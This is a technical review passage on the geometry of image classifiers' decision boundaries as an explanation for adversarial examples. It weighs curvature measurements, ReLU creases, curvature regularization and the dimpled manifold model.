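Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along the straight line from one goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped suddenly where the line crossed the decision boundary, whereas with a single flat boundary it would have fallen steadily to zero there and then risen at the same rate. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the natural example's class, because otherwise persistence would be about the same on both sides.

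This is the paper's best evidence, since it compares points on either side of one boundary and doesn't depend on where the attack stopped. But any smooth boundary looks flat from close enough, so by the strict definition persistence must fall toward zero as the boundary is approached from either side. The reported values instead drop abruptly at the crossing, probably because of the bisection used to compute them. Just before the crossing, very small noise changes the label often, but somewhat larger noise may change it less often if the boundary bends away on all sides. The bisection can skip the very small noise levels and report a larger one. The reported values are then not true persistence, but they still show an asymmetry, because on the wrong class's side larger noise does not make the label more stable in the same way.

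The asymmetry could arise without smooth curvature. With 1,000 classes and only flat boundaries, two points equally far from the boundary between them can differ in persistence by a factor of up to 6.5 if one has a single boundary nearby and the other has hundreds. The second point would be in a corner formed by flat pieces, which is hard to distinguish from a rounded bulge by measuring persistence under noise. The evidence is also limited, as the published graphs show only two such lines, both starting from goldfinches and using VGG16. On the second line, the values depended noticeably on the choice of γ.

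Low persistence doesn't show which class surrounds the adversarial example either. As the noise around the indigo bunting example grew, "goldfinch" became the most common label for a short range of noise levels, and then other classes became more common. Around two other adversarial examples of the goldfinch, one on AlexNet and one on VGG16, "goldfinch" never became the most common label. In all of these cases, a random step easily leaves the wrong-class region, but it often leads to a third class.

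### The angle of the crossing

To explain the drop, Bell and colleagues measured the angle at which such lines meet the decision boundary. They located the crossing point to machine precision and drew 5,000 random points around it with a standard deviation of one millionth. They attacked each point to get a partner on the other side of the boundary, then bisected between each pair to find a point on the boundary. These boundary points spread out along the boundary and hardly at all perpendicular to it, so the direction in which they vary least approximates the perpendicular.

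Lines between two natural test images crossed the decision boundary obliquely. Lines from natural to adversarial examples also crossed it obliquely, but at closer to a right angle. Bell and colleagues suggest that the boundary's oblique position relative to the data may contribute to adversarial vulnerability.

The angle doesn't measure curvature, however, because a line can cross a flat surface at any angle. Detecting a bend would require comparing the perpendicular at several points along the boundary, and 5,000 points within about a millionth of each other give only one perpendicular. An oblique crossing can produce low persistence even when the boundary is flat. If a line meets a flat boundary at 5 degrees to the surface, a point 1 unit past the crossing is only 0.087 from the boundary, and its persistence is 0.17 instead of the 1.91 it would have after a perpendicular crossing. This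 effect is the same on both sides of the boundary, so it can't explain the asymmetric drop.

They also found that the network's gradients were not perpendicular to the boundary, which they attribute to the network having more than two classes. At a smooth boundary point where two classes tie, the gradient of F is always perpendicular to the boundary. The gradient of a training loss generally isn't, because it also depends on the other classes. The finding therefore depends on which gradient is used and is not a sign of unusual geometry.

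If oblique boundaries were an important cause, training a network to avoid them should make it much harder to attack. Bell and colleagues ran an approximate test of this on MNIST digits projected onto 28 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, so that they knew the image manifold exactly. They trained a network with a penalty on gradients that point off this flat manifold. The network became slightly more robust to both a single-step attack and PGD, but not enough for them to call it robust to PGD, and adversarial training helped significantly more. The penalty doesn't act directly on the angle at which the boundary crosses the manifold, so the small gain is weak evidence either way.

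### From persistence to sharp corners

Bell and colleagues connect these findings to earlier theory in a short passage of their literature review. They first mention the cones of Roth and colleagues. The next sentence states that many theoretical models, such as Shamir's dimples, treat "high curvature and/or sharp corners" as essential to explaining how adversarial examples can lie so near natural ones. That sentence names only the dimples, and the cones are linked to its claim only because they appear in the sentence before. The passage describes other people's work, and none of the paper's experiments tests whether a dimple needs a sharp corner.

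They end by conjecturing that adversarial examples lie near regions surrounded by negatively curved structures, whose surfaces make small angles with the lines between data points, and they compare this with the dimpled manifold model. The drop in persistence partly supports the claim about negative curvature, at least for VGG16. It doesn't give the radius of the bend, so it can't distinguish a sharp corner from a slight bend repeated in thousands of directions.

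Bell's thesis maps label stability along two lines on MNIST, one from a natural 4 to a natural 6 and one from a natural 4 to an adversarial 6. The maps show what Bell describes as sharp curvature, especially on the adversarial line. Bell conjectures from the oblique crossings that sharp corners in the decision regions lead to adversarial examples. But the same chapter leaves open whether curvature and relative dimension are a primary cause of the vulnerability, and notes that the field lacks tools for evaluating curvature. Bell proposes building artificial wedges from flat surfaces that meet at a chosen angle, and checking whether they reproduce the patterns seen in trained networks.

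## How much curvature there is, and how much a cone needs

The noise test and the persistence measurements both indicate that a random step easily leaves the wrong-class region around many adversarial examples. In 3,072 dimensions, this can happen even when the region's boundary looks almost flat, so the region need not be a narrow spike. Random noise moves an input in every direction at once, and the effects of the small bends add up.

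### Small bends in thousands of directions

Roth and colleagues' noise test depends on the average change that noise makes in F, which is ½σ² times the sum of the second derivatives over all n directions. If most of these have the same sign, the sum grows in proportion to n. The first-order change depends only on the noise along the gradient, and its typical size is σ‖∇F‖ whatever n is. When n is large, curvature that is negligible in any one direction can therefore add up to a larger change than the first-order one.

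A worked example shows how little bending is enough. Let the wrong-class region be the inside of a paraboloid, a rounded bowl shape. Let u be the distance along its axis, measured inwards from the tip, and let v be the position in the 3,071 sideways directions. The region is

u > ½κ‖v‖²,

where κ is the size of the curvature at the tip, equal in every sideways direction. (By the sign convention used here this curvature is negative, since the wrong-class region is convex.) Put the adversarial example on the axis at u = 0.3 and add noise with σ = 0.05.

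The noise moves the example by about 0.05 in either direction along the axis, far too little to carry it out through the tip. The squared length of the sideways noise is about 3,071 × 0.05² = 7.68 and hardly varies between draws. At that distance from the axis, the wall of the region is at u = 3.84κ. The example therefore ends up outside in more than half of the draws when 3.84κ exceeds 0.3, or κ exceeds 0.078. A curvature of 0.078 corresponds to a radius of curvature of 12.8, about forty times the depth of 0.3.

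The change around this value is abrupt. Noise of this size removes the example in about one in a billion draws when the boundary is flat, in about 2% of draws at a curvature of 0.05, and in 95% at 0.1.

At the threshold, the region extends 2.8 to each side of the axis at a depth of 0.3, and its wall leans just 12 degrees away from the flat surface that touches the tip, so a drawing of it would look like a shallow bulge. Roth and colleagues' averaged plot can also be explained without a sharp tip. Their sideways steps were up to 1.74 long, and their adversarial examples were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary. By the same calculation, an average curvature of about 0.24 would be enough for a step of 1.74 to leave the region. That corresponds to a radius of roughly eleven times the distance to the boundary. The estimate is rough because it ignores the slant at which their ray enters the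 region.

The bulge also makes noise less likely to carry the natural example in front of it across the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.3 crosses a flat boundary 0.3 away about one time in six. The paraboloid above has receded by more than 10 at the sideways distance this noise covers, so the noise practically never crosses it. A real bulge must end somewhere, which limits the effect, but a gentle bend can still produce the kind of asymmetry that persistence measurements show.

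The calculation assumes that all the directions share the bending. The effect of noise depends on the sum of the curvatures, which has to reach about 240 in the example, or 0.078 per direction when spread over all 3,071. If only 72 directions were curved, each would need a curvature of 3.3, and the radius of curvature would equal the depth. With only ten, the radius would be 0.04, which is a sharp bend. A cone therefore needs sharp curvature only if nearly all directions are exactly flat.

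### Flat in most directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured how the curvature is distributed. For two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, they found the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images and computed the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero. The others had both signs, with a bias towards negative values that also appeared in other networks and on ImageNet.

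Curvatures close to zero don't rule out the gentle paraboloid, because they can add up to a large total over 3,000 directions. If each direction has a curvature of −0.05, the sum is −150, as much as fifteen directions with a curvature of −10. The profile of curvatures doesn't show whether the small curvatures or the large ones contribute more to the sum.

The sign of the average is easier to establish. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, uses it to detect adversarial examples. Near a natural image the boundary bends away, so the average curvature is negative. An adversarial example just across the boundary is on the inside of the same bend, so its average is positive. On LeNet and NiN, the sign was as expected for 93% to 97% of the points, according to the text (the labels in the results table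 have the signs reversed). On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet. The original class had the most positive curvature for 92% of the perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

These results predate Roth and colleagues' plot and support enclosure, the claim that the correct class surrounds the adversarial example in most random directions. But they apply to very small perturbations, and detection got worse when the perturbations were two or five times as long. To save computation, the detector evaluates the second derivatives at the input instead of on the boundary, so, like the noise test, it partly measures how much the scores bend.

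A surrounded region can still connect to a larger region of the same class. In the 2018 study, Fawzi and colleagues paired adversarial examples with natural images of the class that CaffeNet wrongly gave them, and looked for a path between each pair along which the label never changed. They found one for all 1,000 pairs. The paths were only about 0.01% longer than straight lines. The label was tested at very closely spaced points, though this can't rule out a tiny gap. Adversarial examples on this network therefore seem to belong to the main region of the wrong class. A random sideways step leads out of that region, but a step towards a real image of the wrong class usually stays inside it.

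Fawzi and colleagues also connect the curved directions to vulnerability. From the most curved directions at 100 training images, they extracted 200 directions along which the boundary also bends near unseen images. The part of an adversarial perturbation that lies in the subspace spanned by these directions has 64% of the perturbation's length on LeNet and 60% on NiN. The share is 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two images. Noise confined to the subspace also changes many more labels than noise perpendicular to it.

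They conclude that the classifier is most vulnerable along the directions in which the boundary curves. This doesn't mean that the curvature causes the vulnerability. At the nearest boundary point, the adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and the curved directions run along it, so the two can't coincide for a single image. The overlap must come from different images, with the boundary near one image curving along the direction in which another is easy to attack. A network that responds strongly to a small set of visual patterns would produce this overlap, because those patterns would dominate both the gradient and how it changes from place to place.

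### How large the average is

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, report results that can be used to estimate the average curvature, although they used them for another purpose. They restricted the attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, the shortest successful change within the subspace has a length of about r√(n/m). An attacker restricted to a hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs a change about ten times as long as one who can use them all.

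They proved that, for large m, this rule still roughly holds for a curved boundary if the curvature times r is below about 0.2m/n. The condition for a single random direction is far stricter. The factor m/n appears because nearly all of the attacker's path is sideways. Over a sideways distance of r√(n/m), a surface with curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by ½κr²n/m, and the condition keeps this departure below a tenth of r.

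The measured distances were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. With a hundredth of the dimensions, they exceeded it on average by 10% for LeNet on CIFAR-10, 5% for LeNet on MNIST and 4% for two VGG networks on ImageNet. Fawzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the curvature is small.

The excess can also be used to estimate the curvature. If the boundary bulged uniformly towards the image, the excess would be about ½κr × n/m. An excess of 4% then means that κr is roughly 0.0007, and 10% means that it is below 0.002, so the radius of the average bend would be more than 500 times the boundary distance. For an image 0.3 from the boundary, the curvature would be under 0.006, less than a tenth of what the paraboloid example needs. The true value could be higher, because the attacker may reach a different rival class sooner in a random subspace, which would hide part of the bend.

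This is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.24 suggested by Roth and colleagues' distances. The two results come from different networks and different parts of the input space. The estimate from random subspaces describes the boundary near its closest point to a natural image, while Roth and colleagues' plot describes the surroundings of a PGD example well past the boundary. A boundary could be nearly flat at that closest point and curve more around the region behind it. Without both measurements on the same network, the discrepancy remains unexplained.

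Fawzi and colleagues saw very little bending in two-dimensional sections through the boundary, except at junctions where the boundaries with two rival classes meet. These junctions can be perfectly sharp corners, but even a linear classifier has them.

### Fifty directions to the boundary

The series of perpendicular adversarial directions that Paiton and colleagues found is evidence of bending of a different kind. Take a flat boundary at distance d, and suppose that k mutually perpendicular directions reach it at distances D₁ to Dₖ. Then

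(d/D₁)² + … + (d/Dₖ)² ≤ 1.

If the first direction is the shortest possible, D₁ equals d and accounts for the whole sum. Every other direction then runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With nine rival classes and nine flat boundaries, a search that always takes the shortest remaining direction ends after at most nine steps.

Paiton and colleagues found fifty adversarial directions for every CIFAR-10 image they tested. Their search is approximate, so the first direction may not be quite the shortest, but this is unlikely to explain the result because the distance to the boundary grows too slowly from one direction to the next. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the first direction reaches the boundary within 0.1 on 46% of the correctly classified images, the second on 34%, the third on 26% and the tenth on 12%. The boundary must therefore return towards the image in many directions,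 either by curving around it or through separate bulges.

In their 2017 work on transferable adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues also counted perpendicular adversarial directions, but they aligned each one partly with a known attack direction. By the inequality above, k perpendicular directions tilted equally toward a flat boundary can all reach it at a distance of d√k, where d is the shortest distance, so 25 directions need only five times that distance. With directions chosen this way, the count measures how far the attacker's budget exceeds the distance to the boundary and is not evidence that the boundary is curved.

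Paiton and colleagues also object that that method clips any pixel value outside the permitted range, which changes the direction of the perturbation. When they repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular after clipping. The same problem affects He, Li and Song's random directions on MNIST, but it is less damaging to their conclusion that most directions lead back to the original class, which requires widely spread directions but not exactly perpendicular ones.

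Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature with the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the perpendicular to a surface turns as you move along it. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. They evaluated it for 50 images at the points where the first ten adversarial directions reach the boundary. They also restricted the matrix to smaller subspaces to find where the curvature is concentrated.

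Every boundary point had curvatures of both signs. In the ordinary network the average tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues also found. The boundary bent clearly more within the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces, so it bends strongly in some directions and weakly in thousands of others. The average curvature was also larger at these nearby points than where the boundary separates two test images. A check on a much larger network gave similar profiles but covered only ten images.

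The distances grow slowly, which is convincing evidence against a spike that is narrow in all directions but one. The region could still be broad in fifty directions and narrow in the other 3,000.

Paiton and colleagues also dispute the earlier curvature calculations. The formula that Fawzi and colleagues printed in 2018 projects the second derivatives onto the boundary using a gradient that has not been scaled to length 1. When Paiton and colleagues tried a formula of this form on spheres, where the correct curvature is one divided by the radius, it gave large errors. The finding that most directions are nearly flat probably still holds, because an unscaled gradient distorts the projection only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It can corrupt a few of the 3,072 curvature values but can't reduce thousands of others to zero. The error could affect the average curvature more,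 but Paiton and colleagues' own formula also gives a negative average.

Adversarial training flattened the decision boundary, most of all in the adversarial subspaces. It affected the boundary's curvature and its distance from the inputs more than the choice of architecture did.

### Creases in ReLU networks

All of these curvature figures depend on a choice of scale, because many networks have no curvature in the strict sense. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and F is linear within each one. Its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, which have zero curvature, joined at creases, where the curvature is infinite.

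The size of a crease is the angle between the two pieces. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) derives this angle from the gradients of F on the two sides and shows that the positions of the pieces don't affect it. It also argues that the boundary bends more where few ReLUs are active than where most are.

A surface can therefore be full of corners and still be gently curved on a larger scale. Suppose flat pieces 0.1 wide replace the smooth wall of the paraboloid. The surface has to turn by only 0.45 degrees at each crease to follow a radius of 12.8. Its curvature measured over a distance of 0.001 would almost always be zero, and occasionally enormous. Measured over a distance of 1, it would be about 0.078. Noise with a length of 2.8 crosses many creases and has practically the same effect as with the smooth wall.

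Researchers have dealt with this in two ways. Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth unit in place of the ReLU, with little loss of accuracy. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) compared gradients a finite step apart. They explain that the exact second derivatives would describe only a neighbourhood too small to matter for attacks.

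So the existence of "sharp corners" in a ReLU network is trivial. A claim about sharpness is relevant to adversarial examples only if it specifies how much the boundary turns over a distance comparable to the distance from the input to the boundary.

### Does lowering the curvature move the boundary away?

If sharp bending kept the boundary close, training a network to bend less should push the boundary back. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a large effect when they fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for 20 epochs with a penalty on how much the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) changed over a short step. The accuracies under attack are for 20 steps of PGD with a maximum change of 8/255.

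| Network and test images | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under attack | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, under attack | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The improvement seems to be real robustness rather than an effect of gradients that mislead the attack. A hundred steps of PGD lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left it at 44.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature drives the robustness gained from adversarial training rather than being a by-product of it.

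But the penalty applies to the loss and not to the decision boundary, and the loss can be curved when the boundary is perfectly flat. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^−F). If F is linear, the second derivative of this loss along the gradient is

p(1 − p)‖∇F‖²,

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. It is zero in every direction along the boundary. For such a network the penalty acts on the steepness of F and has no bending of the boundary to remove.

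Their theorem also concerns steepness more than bending. Let c be the increase in loss that causes an error, g the gradient of the loss at the image, and ν the largest second derivative, which they assume to be positive. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the shortest adversarial perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

For small ν the bound is close to c/‖g‖, the first-order distance. It falls to half of that when νc/‖g‖² is 4, and the slope then triples on the way to the boundary. For the bound to fall to a tenth of the first-order distance, the slope would have to become 19 times as steep. Such steepening can put the boundary closer than the gradient at the image suggests, but it can also happen when the boundary is a flat plane.

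In the trained networks, the direction of largest second derivative largely aligns with the gradient. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average alignment was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, against about 0.02 for random directions. So much of the curvature that the theorem uses is change in slope on the way to the boundary, especially after fine-tuning.

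Another of their comparisons helps separate the steepness of the loss at the image from how the loss changes further away. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network before and after adversarial fine-tuning, with a maximum change of 4/255. A single-step attack reduced accuracy to 38.0% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after. A 20-step attack reduced it to 0.2% before and 56.9% after. The single-step figures depend mainly on the first-order distance, which appears to have grown. The larger change is that the extra steps now lower accuracy by only about 4 points, compared with almost 38 before. Within the 4/255 limit, the loss no longer gets much steeper or changes its steepest direction much.

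Later work constrains gradient and curvature together, which leaves the same ambiguity. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) argues that small gradients are not enough, because with high curvature the gradient can be large a short distance away. For a change of length r, it estimates the effect on the output as at most about

r‖∇f(x)‖ × (1 + rC),

where f is the model's output and C is its curvature. For the units to match, C must be the second derivative relative to the gradient, so multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't alter it. That makes it a better measure than the curvature of the loss. The work presents low curvature as necessary for robustness, but an upper limit on the damage shows only that low curvature helps to guarantee it. A large second derivative that makes F rise faster along the attacker's path does no harm.

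*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalizes an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network. The bound is easy to compute if no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, but that condition also limits the gradient. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) instead reduces the curvature of individual units. This largely prevented the loss of robustness on new images that occurs when adversarial training goes on too long. Since those networks were also adversarially trained, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary's shape.

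Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated the curvature of the decision boundary. The attack uses only the labels that the network returns. It finds successive boundary points in a plane through the image, fits a circle to them and takes the inverse of its radius. The calculation uses only angles, so the result is the curvature multiplied by the current length of the perturbation. A value of 0.5 means that the radius is twice that length.

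The table compares eight CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, for perturbations of length between 1 and 2. Sun reports logarithms, and the values here are converted from them assuming they are natural logarithms.

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Curvature × perturbation length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.53 |
| Robust to Euclidean attacks | 66.44% | 0.17 |
| Robust to Euclidean attacks | 78.80% | 0.036 |
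| Robust to Euclidean attacks | 83.68% | 0.044 |
| Robust to maximum-norm attacks | 54.92% | 0.15 |
| Robust to maximum-norm attacks | 57.14% | 0.19 |
| Robust to maximum-norm attacks | 59.64% | 0.18 |
| Robust to maximum-norm attacks | 67.73% | 0.048 |

The ordinary network has by far the most curved boundary. Among the robust networks, curvature does not always fall as robustness rises. The most robust network in the Euclidean group is slightly more curved than the second, and the least robust one in the other group is flatter than the next two. Similarly, Durgule trained small networks on pictures of clothing and found that the gradient's direction was about equally stable during an attack in adversarially trained networks whose robustness differed substantially.

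Sun's absolute curvature values deserve little trust, because changing the attack settings raised the estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 0.53 to between 4 and 6 over the same range of perturbation lengths. Comparisons under identical settings are safer, and one bears on whether sharp bending brings the boundary close. Sun compared targeted attacks, which have to reach a particular class, with untargeted ones, which may cross into any other class and therefore reach the closest boundary. For perturbations shorter than 1 on CIFAR-10, the estimated curvature was 0.19 for targeted attacks and 0.09 for untargeted ones. The untargeted attacks progressed faster even though their boundary was flatter, so Sun warns against treating high curvature as a direct sign that an attack will succeed.

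If the decision boundary bends away from the image more sharply while its nearest point to the image stays fixed, the wrong-class region shrinks on every side of that point. This negative curvature makes adversarial directions rarer and easier to leave by a sideways step, but it doesn't bring the boundary closer to the image.

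## The dimpled manifold model, premise by premise

In June 2021, Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed an explanation for the boundary's closeness to natural images that doesn't rely on sharper bending. In their dimpled manifold model, the whole boundary runs alongside the data, with only shallow bends at individual examples. They revised the model in June 2022.

In *A New Theory of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Shamir lists three puzzles that motivate the dimpled manifold model. First, almost any cat image is a tiny distance from images that a network confidently labels as cars, planes, frogs or any other class. Second, the change that makes the network label the cat as a car looks nothing like a car. Third, a network adversarially trained with shuffled labels still recognises most cats. Shamir promises a simple and intuitive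 explanation of all three.

### Two pictures of the data

The usual drawing of a classifier shows a line roughly halfway between two clusters of images, such as cats and guacamole. In this drawing, a short step from a cat can reach the line only if the line has a long, thin spike aimed at that cat, so someone who starts from the drawing will naturally look for spikes.

Shamir and colleagues object that the drawing gives the data as many dimensions as the space around it. They picture the data on a sheet with fewer dimensions than that space. If the images are ink dots on paper, the boundary is a clear film that lies almost flat along the paper, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamoles. Every dot is therefore close to the film, even though a cat may be a long way from the nearest guacamole along the paper.

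The film could instead cut through the sheet of paper at a right angle along the borders between cats and guacamoles. This works well when the classes are neatly divided, but when they are mixed together on a curved sheet, the film has to follow every border between them. A film that runs alongside the sheet only has to move slightly up or down at each dot. Shamir and colleagues accept that this advantage disappears for simple data, and they expect no dimples if all the examples lie in a flat subspace and a flat boundary within it separates the classes.

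### The premises

The model combines four claims:

1. Natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space.
2. Early in training, the decision boundary gets very close to this surface (clinging).
3. Later in training, the boundary bends slightly at each training example, so that the example ends up on the correct side (dimpling).
4. The network's scores change steeply in directions perpendicular to the surface.

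There is good evidence for the first claim, though it is less clear how near the images are to the surface. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images, and 216 directions for 95%. On MNIST the numbers are 86 and 153.

The remaining 5% is large compared with adversarial distances. If each of the 3,072 values has a standard deviation of about 0.25, the total variance is 192, and 5% of that is 9.6. A typical image is then about 3 units from the 216-dimensional subspace, which is thirty times a boundary distance of 0.1. A curved surface could pass much closer to the images than a flat one, but the variance figures don't establish that it does.

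### From the premises to the distance

Let z be a position along the paper and y the height above it, so that natural images have y = 0. Let b(z) be the height of the film at z, with the cat region above the film and the guacamole region below. The small distance then follows in three steps:

1. Clinging keeps the film within some small height h of the paper, and the dimples are shallow enough not to change this, so b(z) stays between −h and h.
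2. Dimpling makes b(z) negative at each cat and positive at each guacamole, so the network labels them correctly.
3. A straight move down from a cat reaches the film after a distance of −b(z). The boundary distance is therefore at most h.

This argument depends entirely on the film staying within h of the images. The dimension of the surface doesn't appear in the inequality, but it explains how the boundary can be close to every image while the classes stay far apart, and why so many directions lead off the surface.

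Dimpling works against the conclusion that adversarial examples lie close to natural images, because it moves the decision boundary away from those images. Before a dimple forms, the boundary may run straight through an image or pass it on the wrong side. The depth of the dimple limits how far away the boundary can be. In this model, a correctly classified image is close to the boundary because its dimple is shallow, and the bend can be gentle if the dimple is wide compared with its depth.

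Without steep scores, the model would not explain why real networks are often very confident on both sides of the boundary, because a shallow dimple could leave the correct class barely ahead. Shamir and colleagues give an example with artificial data, generated from 128 variables and spread over 3,072 input values. The two closest examples were about 25 apart, but adversarial perturbations with an average length of about 0.5 were enough to go from at least 90% confidence in one class to at least 90% in the other.

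With two classes, 90% confidence corresponds to a margin F of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so F falls by at least 4.4 over a distance of about 0.5, an average slope of nearly 9 per unit length. Between two examples of opposite classes, each with 90% confidence, the same fall would span at least 25 units, an average slope below 0.18. The scores therefore have to change about fifty times as fast in the adversarial direction.

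This makes the second and fourth premises hard to separate. By the first-order formula, a network with moderate margins and steep perpendicular slopes must have a boundary close to its images, and one with a close boundary and confident predictions must have steep slopes. Either premise can therefore replace the other in the derivation. Neither explains why a network should end up this way, so the explanation has to come from how the network learns.

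### Small pushes on a metal sheet

Shamir and colleagues compare training to shaping a metal sheet, which represents the decision boundary, with many small pushes. Each training example pushes the sheet slightly towards the side where that example would be misclassified, so cat images push it down and guacamole images push it up. Where the two classes are mixed, the pushes largely cancel over a wide area, and the sheet stays near the data. Close to a single example, that example's push dominates and leaves a shallow dent.

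The usual training loss explains why the dents stop growing. With the two-class loss log(1 + e^−F), the strength with which an example pushes its own margin upwards is

1/(1 + e^F).

This is one half when the example is on the boundary and only 1% when F reaches 4.6. If F rises by 46 per unit length away from the boundary, the example reaches that margin at a distance of 0.1. After that, the example hardly affects training. The loss does not measure distance, so training does little to deepen the dent further.

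Melamed and colleagues make a similar argument for two-layer networks. The gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so training effectively stops once the smallest margin reaches a power of the logarithm of the number of input values. The length of an image grows much faster, as the square root of the number of input values.

Unlike the metal sheet in the analogy, a real network changes its boundary by changing shared weights, so training on one example can also move the boundary in places far from that example. The picture of local dents assumes that these distant effects cancel out or stay small.

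### Cats, guacamole and noise

The model resolves the first puzzle by making the "guacamole" beside a cat unrelated to what guacamole looks like. The film passes below the cats and above the guacamoles, so all the space just below it is labeled guacamole, including the part under each cat. For the same reason, there is a "cat" just above every guacamole.

This is straightforward with two classes. But the puzzle in Shamir's abstract concerns any desired class, and a sheet in a room has only two sides. A real image manifold has thousands of perpendicular directions, so the explanation has to be that the boundaries to different classes lie close by in different directions. Paiton and colleagues found that the mix of classes among the fifty nearest adversarial directions depends on the image. In an ordinary network, the mix was least varied around cars and most varied around trucks. Their search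 accepts whichever other class is nearest, so a class that rarely appears may still be only slightly further away.

The model similarly explains why adversarial perturbations need not resemble the target class. Changes that make a cat look more like guacamole run along the image manifold, and a perturbation perpendicular to the manifold contains none of these changes.

That explains why no guacamole is visible, but the perturbation also looks like noise partly because of how the attacker measures its size, as Shamir and colleagues point out. Attacks with a maximum-norm limit usually change every value by the same amount, however little that value affects the classifier's output. Changes in the background that would otherwise be tiny become as large as those around the object, so the result resembles uniform noise. Euclidean attacks keep the relative sizes of the changes, and their perturbations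 tend to follow the object's outline.

The model also offers a reason why robust networks tend to be less accurate. A network needs deeper dimples to move the boundary further from each image. Where images of different classes are close together, the boundary has to swing from well below one image to well above the next, and test images in between can end up on the wrong side.

Putting numbers on this explanation makes it less convincing. If the nearest image of another class is 10 units away, a film that passes 1 unit below the first image and 1 unit above the second needs an average slope of only 0.2. The data therefore leave plenty of room for dimples ten times deeper than those in ordinary networks. If deep dimples reduce accuracy, it is more likely because they are hard to learn than because they don't fit between the images.

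### Watching the boundary during training

To look for the two phases directly, Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a width of 4,000 on artificial one- and two-dimensional data, where one can draw the whole decision boundary. They followed the boundary through training, and it behaved as the dimpled manifold model describes, first approaching the data and then bending around individual examples.

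This shows that the two phases can happen, but not that they have to. In similar small experiments, Melamed and colleagues found that a network trained with smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights can separate the classes with a boundary that cuts almost perpendicularly through the sheet of data instead of staying close to it.

For natural images, Shamir and colleagues trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, one for the classes with even index numbers (planes, birds, deer, frogs and ships) and one for those with odd index numbers (cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks). After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they used PGD to estimate the average distance from 100 randomly chosen training images to the boundary between the two groups. The average fell during the first epochs and then stayed roughly constant.

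They interpret the fall as clinging and the plateau as dimpling, since shallow dimples should barely change the average. The fall is direct evidence that the boundary approached the images. The evidence for dimples is much weaker, because a boundary that had stopped moving would give the same plateau. The average also mixes two kinds of movement, because the boundary has to move towards misclassified images and cross them but stay on the correct side of the others.

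The grouping matters too. Cats and deer are now in different classes, as are cars and ships, while cats and trucks share a label. Clinging should be most useful when classes are this mixed, so a task with two visually distinct classes would have been a harder test.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* provides an independent check by using DeepFool to track the average boundary distance of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The published graphs cover MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Before the first weight update, the images are very close to the boundary. The average distance jumps to its highest level after one epoch, then declines, quickly at first and more slowly later. The decline continues even when the error rates hardly change any more.

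The later part of this curve agrees with the fall that Shamir and colleagues saw. They measured at the end of each epoch, so their graph would miss a jump away from the images during the first epoch. Afterwards, one curve levels off and the other keeps falling slightly, but they come from different networks and data.

Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary, which suggests that the boundary follows the whole region of the data rather than coming close only at the training examples. If each dimple tightly surrounded a single training image, test images would fall outside the dimples and should lie at different distances from the boundary. The dimples must therefore be wide enough to cover unseen images too, which is also necessary for the network to classify those images correctly.

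The same study suggests one reason for the decline. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary moved towards them during training. When the boundary crosses such an image, the image becomes correctly classified but is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for the correct group. This resembles the start of a dimple. These crossings explain only part of the decline, because the distances of correctly classified images also fell more generally.

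### A boundary that starts close

In the small artificial experiments, the decision boundary has to move to reach the data, but Shamir and colleagues concede that in high dimensions it already starts close.

Suppose an image has d values of size about 1, so its length is about √d. With the usual random starting weights, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both about 1. Dividing the output by the gradient's length gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, which is about 1, or 1/√d of the image's length.

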